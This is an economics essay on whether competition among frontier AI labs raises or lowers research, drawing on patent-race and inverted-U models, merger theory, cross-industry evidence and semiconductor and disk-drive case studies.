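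Frontier labs have both kinds of cost. Anthropic's long-term commitments to Google and Amazon resemble Loury's one-off investment, while salaries and rented chips that a lab could give up are closer to Lee and Wilde's continuous spending. The distinction matters less for the pace of progress, since more firms bring the invention forward in both models. In Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, however, the number of firms affects neither the number of research projects nor the effort spent on them.

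These models also have limits that matter for AI. They generally let each firm buy as much research as it likes at a fixed price. If labs are bidding for the same scarce chips and researchers, part of any extra spending will only raise prices. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) points out that most of these models describe a single invention or a winner-take-all race, whereas AI labs release one system after another. The models also leave out the possibility that winning puts people in danger, which economists have added in recent models of AI races.

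### Business stealing

Some of the spending in a race changes only who wins. The two firms in the simple contest could agree to spend 1 each instead of 25, which would keep their odds equal and save them 48 in total. Economists use the term "business stealing" for the part of a firm's gain that is only a rival's loss.

In Loury's race, the extra spending brings the invention forward. Even so, he found that if the prize equals the invention's social value, each firm invests more than is best for society. When research needs a certain scale to be efficient, too many firms also enter the race.

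Arrow's reasons for expecting too little research and Loury's for expecting too much can both apply to the same market. Shapiro notes that if several firms would have made the same discovery independently, the winner contributes only the benefit of having it earlier. Suppose a lab releases a new capability a month before its rival would have. Customers gain one month of use, but the lab might win contracts that last for years, in which case it gains far more from hurrying than customers do. If no other lab was close to developing the capability, the lab's incentive is more likely to be too weak.

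### Head starts and discouraged laggards

In Loury's model, as in those of Lee and Wilde and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), past research does not affect a firm's current chance of success. No firm can pull ahead, so all compete until the end. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines races in which past research does improve a firm's chances.

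In their starting example, a firm's chance of discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. Two firms have the same technology, but one begins slightly earlier. The prize would cover the cost of one research programme but not two. However small the head start, the later firm drops out immediately because it can foresee what would happen if both continued. The early firm would be the first to gain enough experience to break even despite its rival. It would then certainly stay in, and the later firm, still facing a loss, would have to quit.

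The example works only if the follower can never overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways it might. If research has several stages, a follower can get lucky, finish a stage first and become the favourite. Firms may also see each other's progress only after a delay, which gives a follower time to catch up before the leader responds. In both cases the firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and a firm that falls far enough behind gives up. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the smallest lead again becomes decisive.

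Both conditions hold to some extent in AI. Progress comes in generations of models, and labs keep their best systems private for a time. Meta and SpaceXAI are still trying to catch up, as one would expect if leapfrogging is possible. Their rich parent companies may also stay in the race for reasons the theory leaves out, such as not wanting to depend on a rival's models.

Later models differ on whether a lead tends to grow. Harris and Vickers (1987) studied races with several stages and uncertain progress. According to Gilbert, the firm that finishes a stage first in such models usually invests at least as much as before and is more likely to win the final prize. Doraszelski (2003) showed that the laggard may work harder instead. In his simulations, a leader can rely on its existing knowledge and cut spending, which gives the laggard a chance to catch up. If experience has diminishing returns,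 the laggard always invests more than the leader.

Price competition also affects which firm has the strongest reason to innovate. Boone found that the most efficient firm places the highest value on a new production method when firms compete aggressively, and the least efficient firm does when competition is weak. A price war among labs might therefore help the leader stay ahead, even if it looked like healthy competition.

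### The escape-competition effect and the inverted U

*Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship*, by Aghion and colleagues (2005), centers on how close rivals are. In its model, each industry has two firms that sell the same product and are either tied or one step apart in cost. Imitation keeps the gap from growing beyond one step, so the leader has no reason to do research. "More competition" in this model means that tied firms find it harder to collude on price.

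In the earlier example, suppose both firms have a cost of 80. If they collude fully, they charge 90 and split a profit of 100. In a price war, they earn nothing. If only one firm cuts its cost to 70, it earns 200, whether or not the two were colluding before. If the laggard then catches up, they split 225 if they collude and earn nothing if they don't.

| How tied firms set prices | Gain to a tied firm from pulling ahead | Gain to a laggard from catching up |
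|---|---|---|
| Full collusion | 200 − 50 = 150 | 112.5 |
| Half the profit of full collusion | 200 − 25 = 175 | 56.25 |
| Price war | 200 − 0 = 200 | 0 |

Tougher competition gives evenly matched firms more reason to innovate, because taking the lead lets a firm escape that competition (the escape-competition effect). But tougher competition also discourages firms that have fallen behind, because catching up would mean competing with the leader on price.

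The overall effect depends on how much time industries spend with firms tied and how much with a leader and a laggard. Whinston (2012), in *Comment on "Competition and Innovation"*, explains how this produces an inverted U. When competition is weak, laggards catch up quickly and tied firms have little incentive to pull ahead, so firms are tied in most industries. Somewhat more competition then mainly encourages tied firms to innovate, and innovation rises. When competition is fierce, one tied firm soon pulls ahead and laggards rarely catch up, so most industries have a leader and a laggard. Still more competition then mainly discourages laggards, and innovation falls.

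Innovation doesn't have to follow an inverted U as competition intensifies. In the table, a tied firm's gain from innovating rises by only a third between full collusion and a price war, while the laggard's gain falls to zero. With numbers like these, innovation could well fall at every step. Whether data from real industries show an inverted U is a separate question.

Shapiro points out that the model behind the curve assumes that no new firms enter, that a laggard cannot develop a different kind of product or leap past the leader, and that the leader gains nothing from going further ahead. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI. The model also does not imply that having fewer firms would be good for innovation when competition is very strong. If its two firms merged, the merged firm would stop innovating, since it would already have the maximum lead over imitators. The curve is relevant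 only to how hard a fixed number of labs compete on price, which is one of the three kinds of concentration.

### Shapiro's reconciliation

Arrow and Schumpeter disagree less than their reputations suggest, because Arrow focused on profits before an invention and Schumpeter on profits after it. In Whinston's account, competition before an invention strengthens a firm's reason to innovate by lowering what it earns if it doesn't innovate, while competition afterwards weakens that reason by lowering what it earns if it succeeds. Firms can compete intensely to produce the next invention in a market where the winner then earns high profits for years.

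Shapiro builds on this with three principles, which he calls contestability, appropriability and synergies. Sales are contestable if a firm can win or keep profitable customers by offering them something better. He expresses a firm's gain from innovating through its sales *X* and its profit margin per unit *M*. If *X*₀ and *M*₀ are the values without the innovation, and Δ marks the change that the innovation brings, then

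gain = *X*₀Δ*M* + *M*₀Δ*X* + Δ*M*Δ*X*.

The unthreatened monopolist sells *X*₀ = 10 units at a margin of *M*₀ = 10. Innovation raises both by 5, so it gains 50 + 50 + 25 = 125. The inventor in a competitive market starts with no profitable sales and ends with 20 units at a margin of 10, a gain of 200. The threatened monopolist would have no sales if somebody else invented instead, so its gain is the whole 15 × 15 = 225. In this formula, market structure affects the gain only by changing *X*₀, *M*₀ and the customers that a better product can win.

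By the same formula, if a safety improvement attracts customers or lets a lab charge more, rivalry should affect the incentive to invest in it much as it does for any other improvement. If the improvement mainly protects people other than the lab's customers, sales and margins hardly change, so the commercial incentive should be close to zero whether the lab has one rival or ten. Liability or the threat of regulation could increase that incentive.

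Appropriability is the extent to which an innovator keeps the benefits of its innovation. Dasgupta and Stiglitz studied the case where the inventor has no exclusive rights. Suppose the invention cuts the cost to 50, any firm can develop it independently, and the firms that do so compete by choosing how much to produce. One such firm earns 625, two earn 278 each, three earn 156 each and four earn 100 each. If the research costs 150, the market supports at most three successful firms. Each additional firm reduces the others' reward, so without exclusive rights, competition tends to weaken the reason to invest. Gilbert finds that this pattern usually holds, with some exceptions, and that exclusive rights usually reverse it.

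AI labs are somewhere between a monopolist and a competitor. Shapiro warns against treating fast imitation as strong competition. Ten labs could race hard while each kept its methods secret, and two labs could copy each other so quickly that neither earned much from going first. If labs became better at hiding their methods, the rewards for innovation could rise even if the number of labs stayed the same.

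The synergies principle concerns firms' ability to innovate, while the other two concern their incentive. Firms often need complementary assets to turn research into products, so a merger that combines those assets can speed innovation. But the merger may also slow innovation by removing a rival. For example, suppose a new model would raise Lab A's profit by 100, of which 40 comes from customers who leave Lab B. If the project costs 80, Lab A will go ahead. If the two labs merge, the 40 taken from Lab B is no longer a gain, so the model adds only 60 and the merged lab will drop the project.

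For this reason, Shapiro would presume that a merger between two of a very few direct research rivals slows innovation, unless the firms can show that it lets them keep more of the benefits or combine their abilities. Whinston broadly agrees. He cites Pakes and McGuire's simulation of an industry with three or four active firms on average, in which a merger of the whole industry cut customers' gains by almost two-thirds and sharply reduced innovation. He adds that a merger could increase research when each invention makes the next one easier, because a firm's discoveries then help its rivals, and a merged firm would count that help as its own gain.

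The size of that benefit in AI depends on how much labs learn from each other's models. SpaceX's takeover of xAI did not reduce research rivalry, because it left the number of labs unchanged. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would remove one of each lab's closest rivals, and the two would need to learn a great deal from each other to make up for the lost competition.

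## Across many industries, does competition raise research spending?

On balance, studies that cover many industries find that firms innovate more when they face more competition, but the result varies between countries and several of the best-known findings have proved fragile. Most of the studies measure innovation by counting patents, even though the question is usually about research spending. Many firms do not publish what they spend, and British companies did not have to until 1990. A patent can be worth billions or almost nothing, so economists usually give more weight to patents that later patents cite often.

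### Why the question is hard to test

Innovation and market structure affect each other. A firm that invents something useful takes customers from its rivals and earns more, so its market becomes more concentrated. Someone who compared industries at a single moment might conclude that the concentration had caused the invention. Aghion and colleagues, who developed the inverted-U model, warn that this bias makes competition look worse for innovation than it is. Inventing something new is also easier in some industries than in others, whatever their structure.

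Economists account for these differences by comparing each industry with itself over time. To separate cause from effect, they look for events that changed competition for reasons unrelated to innovation, such as a privatisation or the end of an import quota. They call such an event an instrument.

Competition is hard to measure. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, point out that the number of firms, concentration and profit margins all result from deeper conditions, such as barriers to entry and customers' willingness to switch. Fierce price competition can drive out weak firms and leave a more concentrated market. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, argue that changes in a number of US industries probably reflect competition rather than its decline.

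Profit margins are an especially misleading measure of competition for firms that do a lot of research, because companies normally deduct research costs when calculating operating profit. Suppose a lab earns $100 million from a service that costs $40 million to run. If it spends $20 million on research, its margin is 40 percent. If it spends $60 million, with the same customers and rivals, its margin is zero, which is what economists expect under perfect competition.

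### The inverted U in British data

Aghion and colleagues tested their theory on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition as one minus an industry's average profit margin, so a score of 1 means no margin and 0.9 means a margin of 10 percent. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations.

Patents peaked at a competition score of about 0.95, or a margin of about 5 percent. The preferred estimates imply that the same industry would produce over a third fewer patents with a margin of 10 percent, and about 44 percent fewer with no margin at all. The curve hardly changed when the estimates used the Thatcher-era privatisations, the European Single Market programme and remedies imposed on particular industries by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission as instruments for competition. It was steeper in industries whose firms had similar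 productivity, as the theory predicts if firms innovate to escape competition with close rivals.

When Aghion and colleagues measured R&D spending instead of patents, they still found an inverted U, but it was not statistically significant because far fewer firms reported their spending. The most famous evidence for the inverted U is therefore weak on research spending itself.

The statistician Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the same data with a line that could bend at any level of competition, or not at all. He found a probability of more than 99 percent that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. But that result depends on assuming that all 17 industries, from furniture to communications, share one curve. Gelman also remained concerned about the measurements, including relating patents to profit margins in the same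 year without allowing for the time research takes.

### Tests in other countries

Work on the United States shows how easily the result can change. In a 2011 draft, the economist Aamir Hashmi studied 7,789 listed US manufacturers from 1976 to 2001 and found that competition raised innovation throughout. The published version, *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013), used exchange rates as the instrument instead of the draft's other measures of foreign competition, and found a mildly negative relationship.

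Hashmi reconciled both results with the British curve by adjusting the theory. In the draft, Hashmi assumed that rivals in US industries were technologically closer to each other than rivals in British ones. In the published paper, as Griffith and Van Reenen quote it, Hashmi assumed the opposite. The gap between firms, as measured in the draft, averaged 0.49 in both countries. Because the theory can fit either result by changing an assumption that the data barely support, it gives little guidance about a new industry.

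Results elsewhere are just as mixed. *Market Structure and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2024), a survey partly funded by the telecoms company Orange, describes several. Correa and Ornaghi (2014) found a positive relationship among US manufacturers. Beneito and colleagues (2017) also found one in Spain, where many firms fail when market conditions worsen, and suggested that lagging firms innovate to avoid bankruptcy. In France, Askenazy and colleagues (2013) found an inverted U among large firms but not in the full sample, which included many small ones.

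A laboratory experiment by Aghion and others in 2018 avoids reverse causation because the experimenters set the level of competition. They paired participants in a game and let them choose how much to invest in research. Tougher competition led evenly matched players to invest more and laggards to invest less. This result supports the reasoning behind the inverted U, but it cannot show where real industries lie on the curve.

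Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that the relationship is more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the original British study, so their verdict is not neutral, but their survey lists the contrary results, including studies of Sweden and Japan.

### Chinese imports in Europe and the United States

China's exports grew enormously after it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. This gave economists a large change in competition that was not caused by innovation in the importing countries. Two groups studied its effects and reached opposite conclusions.

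*Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) followed firms in 12 European countries from 1996 to 2007. Those most exposed to Chinese imports cut jobs but produced more patents, adopted more information technology and became more productive. As an instrument for Chinese competition, the study used the removal of product-specific import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization. A Stanford research brief, SCCEI's *How Did Open Trade with China Impact European Firms?*, attributes 14 percent of Europe's technological upgrading between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

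Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation*, matched three decades of US patents to the companies that owned them. Where imports rose, US firms lost sales and profits and cut their R&D spending. Patents also fell in sectors more exposed to imports, after adjusting for other trends in each sector's patenting.

Differences in statistical method do not seem to explain the disagreement. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, Bloom and others later applied Autor's approach to the European data and still found a positive effect. Both groups suggested that Europe and the United States were on opposite sides of the inverted U. In the 1990s, regulation and divided national markets protected European firms, so more competition would have helped there, while US markets may already have been past the peak. The profit margins in Hashmi's draft do not fit this explanation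 well, because they averaged 24 percent in US industries and 5 percent in British ones. But the periods differ and the accounting may too, so the comparison does not rule the explanation out.

Distance from the technological frontier may matter more. As in the inverted-U model, tougher competition may spur firms near the frontier and discourage those far behind. Autor and colleagues found that patenting fell most among firms that were already less profitable and less capital-intensive, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, European firms may have moved skilled staff into research when imports reduced their other work. The imports would then have made research cheaper without necessarily raising the reward for innovation.

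The European result may also be weaker than it first appeared. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On "Trade Induced Technical Change"*, found coding errors in an important check of the patent result. After they corrected the errors, the check no longer showed a statistically significant effect. The US study, which provides more direct evidence on research spending, found that spending fell.

### What a merger adds

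Most of these studies treat competition as a matter of degree, but a merger also lets two former rivals coordinate their research and prices. Federico, Langus and Valletti (2017), in *A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation*, questioned whether the inverted U applies to mergers. In their model, several labs try to discover the same new product, and each lab's success reduces what the others can earn. Merging labs always cut their research effort, and the remaining rivals raise theirs. Total effort usually falls, and consumers are always worse off.

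A simplified version with two labs shows why. Suppose a new product earns 100 if only one lab succeeds and 30 for each lab if both do. A success probability of *p* costs a lab 65*p*². Two independent labs each choose *p* = 0.5, where success is worth 65 to a lab on average because it earns 100 half the time and 30 the other half. If the labs merge and their products are identical, a second success adds nothing. At *p* = 0.5, success in one lab is then worth only 50 to the merged firm, so it cuts its effort in both.

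| | Chance that each lab succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent labs | 50% | 75% |
| Merged, second success adds nothing | 43.5% | 68.1% |
| Merged, second success adds 40 | 52.6% | 77.6% |

In the last row, the products are different enough for one owner to earn 140 from both. D'Annunzio and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, without cost savings or shared knowledge, a merger of two such labs raises innovation only if a second success is worth more to the merged firm than to an independent lab facing a successful rival. In the example, it is worth 30 to the independent lab.

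*Duplicative research, mergers and innovation* (Denicolò and Polo, 2018) challenged a different assumption, that the merged firm would divide its research budget evenly. Suppose each of two labs has a 40 percent chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. If doubling a lab's budget would raise its chance to 70 percent, the merged firm does better by closing one lab and giving its budget to the other. If doubling would raise the chance only to 60 percent, it should keep both. The paper finds that mergers are more likely to help when innovations are valuable and returns to research diminish slowly. Returns may diminish slowly for training runs, since one large run can produce a model that two half-sized runs cannot. This is less clear for experiments, which use much more of the labs' compute.

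*Mergers and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2025) describes a more general model that Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili developed in reply. A merged firm no longer gains when one of its products takes customers from the other, but a merger can also raise profit margins, which makes each new customer more valuable. If cost savings keep prices unchanged, the effect on innovation depends on two measurable quantities. Suppose that when lab A raises its price, 40 percent of the customers it loses go to lab B, but when A improves its model, only 20 percent of the customers it gains come from B. A merger of A and B would then increase their incentive to innovate, but would reduce it if the percentages were reversed.

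Uncertainty about whether a line of research will work can also favour a merger. In *The Effect of Mergers on Innovation* (Das, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2025), each firm can wait and learn from its rival's attempts, but a merged firm has no reason to wait. The benefit of merging is smaller when firms are already confident that the research will succeed. This argument is probably weak for capability research, because leading labs seem fairly confident that more capable models are possible. But Letina (2016) found that a merger tends to reduce the variety of projects that firms pursue, which matters if nobody knows which approach will work.

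Even in models where mergers increase innovation, consumers rarely gain unless the merged firms can share discoveries, cut costs or sell largely separate products.

Direct evidence on mergers across industries is scarce, as the economic consultancy NERA (2023) noted in a study published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Firms also choose when to merge, often because their prospects have changed, so the merger may not have caused any fall in research that follows. Griffith and Van Reenen's survey includes two related cases that suggest different effects of competition. Watzinger and colleagues found that innovation increased substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. Kang found more innovation while prosecuted US cartels operated than after the government stopped them, and attributes this to the extra money the firms had for research.

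### Industries with few firms and large fixed costs

Mobile phone networks resemble frontier AI more closely than most manufacturing does, since a few firms pay very large fixed costs to serve millions of customers. Jeanjean and Houngbonon (2017) studied 50 operators in Western Europe from 2006 to 2015. Investment per operator fell as the number of operators rose, by 14 to 23 percent depending on whether there were four or five. Total investment could rise in the short run but fell in the long run. However, these figures cover spending on networks, and a second AI lab may discover something new, whereas a second network mostly duplicates the first.

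In another study, the same two economists found that competition among wireless operators raised investment where profits exceeded about 37 to 40 percent of revenue and lowered it where profits were smaller. The peak in the British data was at 5 percent. The two studies define profit differently, but the gap is so wide that neither figure is a sound basis for deciding whether AI labs face too much competition.

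Fast technical progress may shift the peak towards weaker competition. Ciriani and Jeanjean (2020) grouped French industries by their rate of progress between 1978 and 2015, and found that productivity growth peaked at higher mark-ups in the groups that progressed faster. By that reasoning, AI might need higher profits than most industries to sustain its research. But the causation could also run the other way, because firms that improve quickly can earn high mark-ups as a result.

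Evidence from the car industry fits the racing models better. Hashmi and Van Biesebroeck estimated that if a fifth firm entered a market of four, each incumbent would innovate about 16 percent less, but the industry as a whole would innovate more. Griffith and Van Reenen reach a similar conclusion from detailed studies of single industries, including disk drives. Total innovation rises when a monopoly gains a rival, and the gains eventually flatten out, but nobody has established where they turn negative.

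For frontier AI, the safest inference is that a move to a single lab would slow capability research. The evidence is much less clear about a fall from five serious contenders to three, especially if the survivors took over the others' chips and staff. The US import study may be a poor guide to AI, because the manufacturers it covers lost sales and profits as they cut research, whereas AI labs raise much of their money from investors and their market is still growing. A price war would therefore hurt research less at AI labs than at those manufacturers, at least until investors began to doubt that the profits would come.

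None of these studies separates safety research from the rest, so a rise in total research spending could hide a fall in safety work.

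## What does the semiconductor industry show?

Chipmaking resembles frontier AI in its costs more than most industries do. Designing a processor and building a factory to make it cost billions of dollars before the first sale, the product improves quickly, and only a few firms stay at the front. Economists can also measure progress by how fast a processor runs instead of counting patents. The closest studies reach different conclusions about monopoly. One finds that Intel would probably have innovated slightly more without its main rival, while another finds that makers of hard disk drives would have innovated less if they had merged into one firm. This evidence concerns only capability, since a faster processor does not endanger the public in the way a more capable AI model might.

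### Intel with and without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies personal computer processors from 1993 to 2004. Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold 95 percent of them, and performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. Because AMD was present throughout, the data cannot show directly what Intel would have done alone. Goettler and Gordon therefore built a model of the industry, chose its parameters so that simulated prices, market shares, research spending and quality gaps came close to the real ones, and then ran it without AMD.

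In the model, buyers decide each quarter whether to keep their old processor or buy a new one, knowing that better ones are coming. Each firm sets a price and a research budget. Its research each quarter either makes its processor 20 percent better or leaves it unchanged. When Intel has the best processor, a quarterly budget of *x* million dollars gives it about an *x*/(*x* + 1,000) chance of improving it. That chance is about 50 percent with a budget of $1 billion, 67 percent with $2 billion and 80 percent with $4 billion.

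A firm that has fallen behind learns from the leader, which economists call a spillover. One step behind, a firm with Intel's abilities would need only about $254 million for a 50 percent chance of success. This helps explain how AMD, with about a quarter of Intel's research budget, could offer processors of similar and sometimes higher quality from 1999.

| Simulated market | Chance per quarter that the best processor improves | Research spending per quarter, all firms | Average price | Buyers' total gains |
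|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 59.9% | $830 million | $194 | $2,978 billion |
| Intel alone | 62.4% | $1,672 million | $297 | $2,857 billion |
| Two identical Intels | 50.1% | $652 million | $147 | $3,012 billion |
| Two identical Intels, no spillover | 43.8% | $486 million | $158 | $3,068 billion |
| A planner who maximises buyers' gains plus profits | 86.9% | $6,672 million | $44 | $4,032 billion |

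Without AMD, the rate of innovation would have been 4.2 percent higher, and after ten years Intel's best processor would have been one full step, or 20 percent, better. Buyers would still have lost about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been about 50 percent higher. Buyers gain 7.1 percent from competition over the 12 years that the data cover, compared with 4.2 percent in the long run, since faster progress takes time to make up for higher prices.

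As a monopolist, Intel would have spent twice as much on research as Intel and AMD did together, but would have innovated only 4.2 percent faster. Much of the gap between spending and innovation comes from diminishing returns and from AMD's ability to get more out of each research dollar. A monopoly AI lab could likewise have a record research budget and make little extra progress.

Innovation is even slower when Intel faces an identical rival, because the two compete so hard on price that a better processor earns less. Buyers are still better off than in the real market, since the low prices are worth more to them than the lost progress.

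All these results come from a simulation of a hypothetical market. The model's monopoly case assumes AMD never existed, which differs from a merger of the two firms.

### Competing with your own old chips

The monopolist innovates more in this model because processors don't wear out, so it has to persuade existing owners to upgrade. In 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases were replacements. Suppose a customer's old processor is worth 100 to them for the rest of its life. A new one worth 130 can sell for at most 30, and one no better than the old one can't sell at all. If Intel stopped improving its processors, it would soon have almost no customers except first-time buyers.

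Intel earns nothing more from a processor once a customer has bought it. This largely removes the replacement effect, a monopolist's reluctance to displace profits it already earns. With no rival, Intel can also charge more for each improvement, which makes research more profitable. In Goettler and Gordon's model, the monopoly therefore innovated more than the duopoly, but when the firms set prices without regard to future sales, the duopoly innovated slightly more.

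They also looked for conditions in which two firms would innovate more than one, and found several:

- **Many first-time buyers.** A monopolist can sell to newcomers without improving its product, while two rivals have to fight over them.
- **Buyers who care a lot about quality and little about price.** The estimates for processors were far from this case.
- **Moderate spillovers.** With a spillover 40 percent as strong as the estimated one, two evenly matched firms would innovate 11.2 percent more than a monopolist.

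Spillovers reduce the leader's reward for innovating, since a rival can copy part of each advance, but without them a firm that falls far enough behind gives up. In the simulations with no spillover, the two firms compete intensely at first, then one stops trying to catch up and the winner slows down. The winner innovates less than a true monopolist would, because the weak rival still limits its prices without threatening its lead.

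Shutting AMD out of part of the market could also raise innovation. AMD had accused Intel of rewarding PC makers that used only Intel processors, and Intel paid $1.25 billion to settle in 2009. In the model, innovation is highest when AMD is shut out of half of the market. Buyers gain most, though only slightly, when it is shut out of 40 percent. If it is shut out of much more than 40 percent, buyers are worse off than with open competition.

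### AMD's decline and recovery

Later events look rather different from the headline result. Intel regained a clear lead in 2006, and AMD's major redesign in 2011 disappointed buyers. For about a decade, Intel's mainstream desktop processors kept four cores (the units that do the computing), and yearly gains in speed became small. In 2017 AMD came back with processors with up to eight cores, and Intel added cores to its mainstream range within the year.

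This fits the common view that competition from AMD pushes Intel to innovate. It also fits the simulation in which the trailing firm gives up and the leader eases off, so it does not refute the model. AMD never left the market, and a weak rival may be worse for progress than either a strong rival or none.

But there were other causes. In the mid-2000s, heat limited the old method of raising clock rates to speed up processors. Intel also had long delays with a new manufacturing process. AMD owed part of its recovery to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which from 2019 made AMD's main processors with a more advanced process than Intel had in volume production. One episode with this many causes can't show how much competition contributed.

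### Hard disk drives, from a crowd to three firms

Disk drives went through several generations of smaller disks, from 14 inches down to 2.5. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) used a model of the industry from 1981 to 1998 to study why established firms moved to new generations later than newcomers. The established firms had a cost advantage and a strong reason to move first and discourage rivals, but they were slow because the new drives would have taken sales from their old ones. This effect alone explains at least 57 percent of the gap.

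In an earlier draft, Igami (2013) found that only about half of established firms ever moved to a new generation, and those that did followed newcomers by roughly two years, a long delay for such a fast industry. The market had 178 different manufacturers over 23 years, so firms with an old product to protect were reluctant to move even in a crowded market. In the same draft's simulations, a ban on foreign drives discouraged innovation. Broad patents made society better off in some cases, but only by preventing wasteful entry.

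Mergers then reduced the number of firms in the industry. Its HHI rose from 806 in 1985 to 3,832 in 2013, according to a presentation by Igami and Uetake (2019). The founder of one manufacturer told them that most mergers were meant to eliminate competitors, "because it's cheaper to buy them than to compete with them".

Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, modelled the fall from a dozen firms to three between 1996 and 2016. In their 2016 draft, they found that a firm's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three. Beyond three, it keeps rising for the most productive firms, stays flat for those in the middle and often falls for the least productive. They call this shape a plateau, in contrast to the inverted U.

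To see what this means for policy, they simulated the industry under different rules about when the authorities start to block mergers. The 2019 results were:

| Fewest firms that mergers may leave | Innovations over the simulated period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 |
| 2 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 48.8 |
| 4 | 49.4 |
| 6 | 50.5 |

Stricter rules therefore give a little more innovation, and the largest losses come from letting the industry shrink to two firms or one. Authorities still have a reason to allow some mergers, because the chance of selling out to a rival is part of firms' incentive to stay in business and invest. The 2016 draft put the best threshold at five firms. The published version concludes that the existing rule of thumb, which stops mergers when three or fewer firms remain, is about right.

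"Innovation" here means making a firm's production more efficient. Igami and Uetake assume that the amount of data that fits on a disk rises steadily regardless of competition, so their work cannot show whether a monopoly would have slowed that rise.

Bennato, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Mergers and innovation*, measured innovation more directly in a study of the mergers that cut the number of disk drive makers from five to three in 2012. They used the record of flash storage makers to estimate what would have happened without the mergers. Seagate and Western Digital spent a larger share of their sales on research than estimated, while all three survivors, including Toshiba, took out fewer patents. Bennato and colleagues think the firms stopped duplicating each other's work and filed fewer patents meant only to block rivals, but the fall in patents could also mean fewer inventions.

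After the mergers, Seagate and Toshiba launched more models, while Western Digital launched fewer. Regulators had made the company run the business it bought from Hitachi separately for years, which may explain why Western Digital's extra research produced so little. Bennato and colleagues accept that the firms may have merged partly for reasons related to innovation, in which case the mergers did not cause all of the change.

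The two industries probably differ because of what made customers upgrade. Disk drives last as long as processors, but people replaced their computers to get a better processor or operating system, and the new drive came with the machine. A disk drive monopolist would therefore have had much less need than Intel to improve on its own old products.

### Progress with one leader: TSMC and ASML

TSMC now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Around 2000, many companies ran leading-edge factories, but by the early 2020s only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still trying to keep up, and TSMC was well ahead. It began volume production of its "7-nanometre" generation in 2018, followed by 5 in 2020, 3 at the end of 2022 and 2 in late 2025. Progress has thus continued under a near-monopoly, although the time between generations has grown.

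TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch company that has been the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Its Japanese rivals never brought one to market. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped pay for its research, much as Amazon and Google have done with Anthropic. Although the three chipmakers were rivals, getting the machine mattered more to each than having a second supplier.

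ASML fits the Intel model quite well. Its machines work for many years, so its new ones have to be better than those its customers already own. TSMC, by contrast, sells new chips every month and could keep selling the old generation, but it has other reasons to keep improving. Samsung and Intel would take its best customers if it stopped, and firms such as Apple and Nvidia compete with each other for the newest process and pay well for it. Competition among a monopolist's customers can replace some of the competition that the monopolist itself lacks.

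Neither company's record proves that monopoly is good for progress, because nobody can observe how fast lithography would have advanced with two suppliers or whether a second supplier could have covered its costs.

### More researchers for the same progress

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target for the whole industry. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers needed has grown by 6 to 7 percent a year, while the rate of improvement has stayed roughly constant.

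A rise in research spending is therefore weak evidence that an industry is speeding up. If chipmakers had held their research effort at its 1970s level, progress would presumably have slowed a great deal. The rising cost of each step also helps explain why so few chipmakers still make the most advanced chips.

### Sharing knowledge by order and by agreement

The US government has twice tried to spread knowledge in the industry. It first did so in 1956 by settling an antitrust case against the Bell telephone system, whose laboratories had invented the transistor. Bell had to license its existing patents to other firms without royalties and stay out of most businesses other than telephones. Because those inventions already existed, free licensing could not weaken the reason to make them. Free licensing of future patents would have been riskier, and Bell could still charge reasonable royalties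 on those. The government broke up AT&T, Bell's parent company, almost three decades later.

The second case is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies and the U.S. government founded in 1987, when Japanese firms were overtaking American ones. A fall in members' research spending would not show that progress had slowed, because it could come from cutting duplicated work. Suppose ten firms each spend $10 million on the same manufacturing problem. If they solve it together for $30 million, their total spending falls by $70 million and all ten still get the solution. Pooling can also raise spending, if firms use it to commit themselves to research that none would fund alone because rivals would copy the results. The same difficulty would arise in using spending to judge joint safety research between AI labs.

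### Which features carry over to AI models

The fixed costs carry over best, since each frontier model, like each generation of chips, costs more than the last.

AI development also has spillovers, and they look strong, given how quickly other labs caught up with GPT-4. If AI resembles the Intel model, labs would at first compete harder as they got better at hiding their methods. But if they hid them so well that followers could not keep up, one lab could end up well ahead, with little pressure to improve quickly.

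AI buyers seem to want the newest product more than PC buyers did. Few people bought the fastest processor available, but many businesses pay extra for closed models that are only a short time ahead of open ones. In Goettler and Gordon's model, competition is more favourable to innovation when customers care this much about quality.

The durability of processors does not carry over to AI models, which customers rent by the month or by the token. A lab keeps earning from an old model for as long as customers use it, so the replacement effect returns. The closest equivalent in the processor model is a chip that wears out quickly. Faster wear slows innovation with one firm or two, and more so with two, because buyers get less use out of a better chip before replacing it. This result is a poor guide to subscriptions, where a better model can win the customer's payment again every month.

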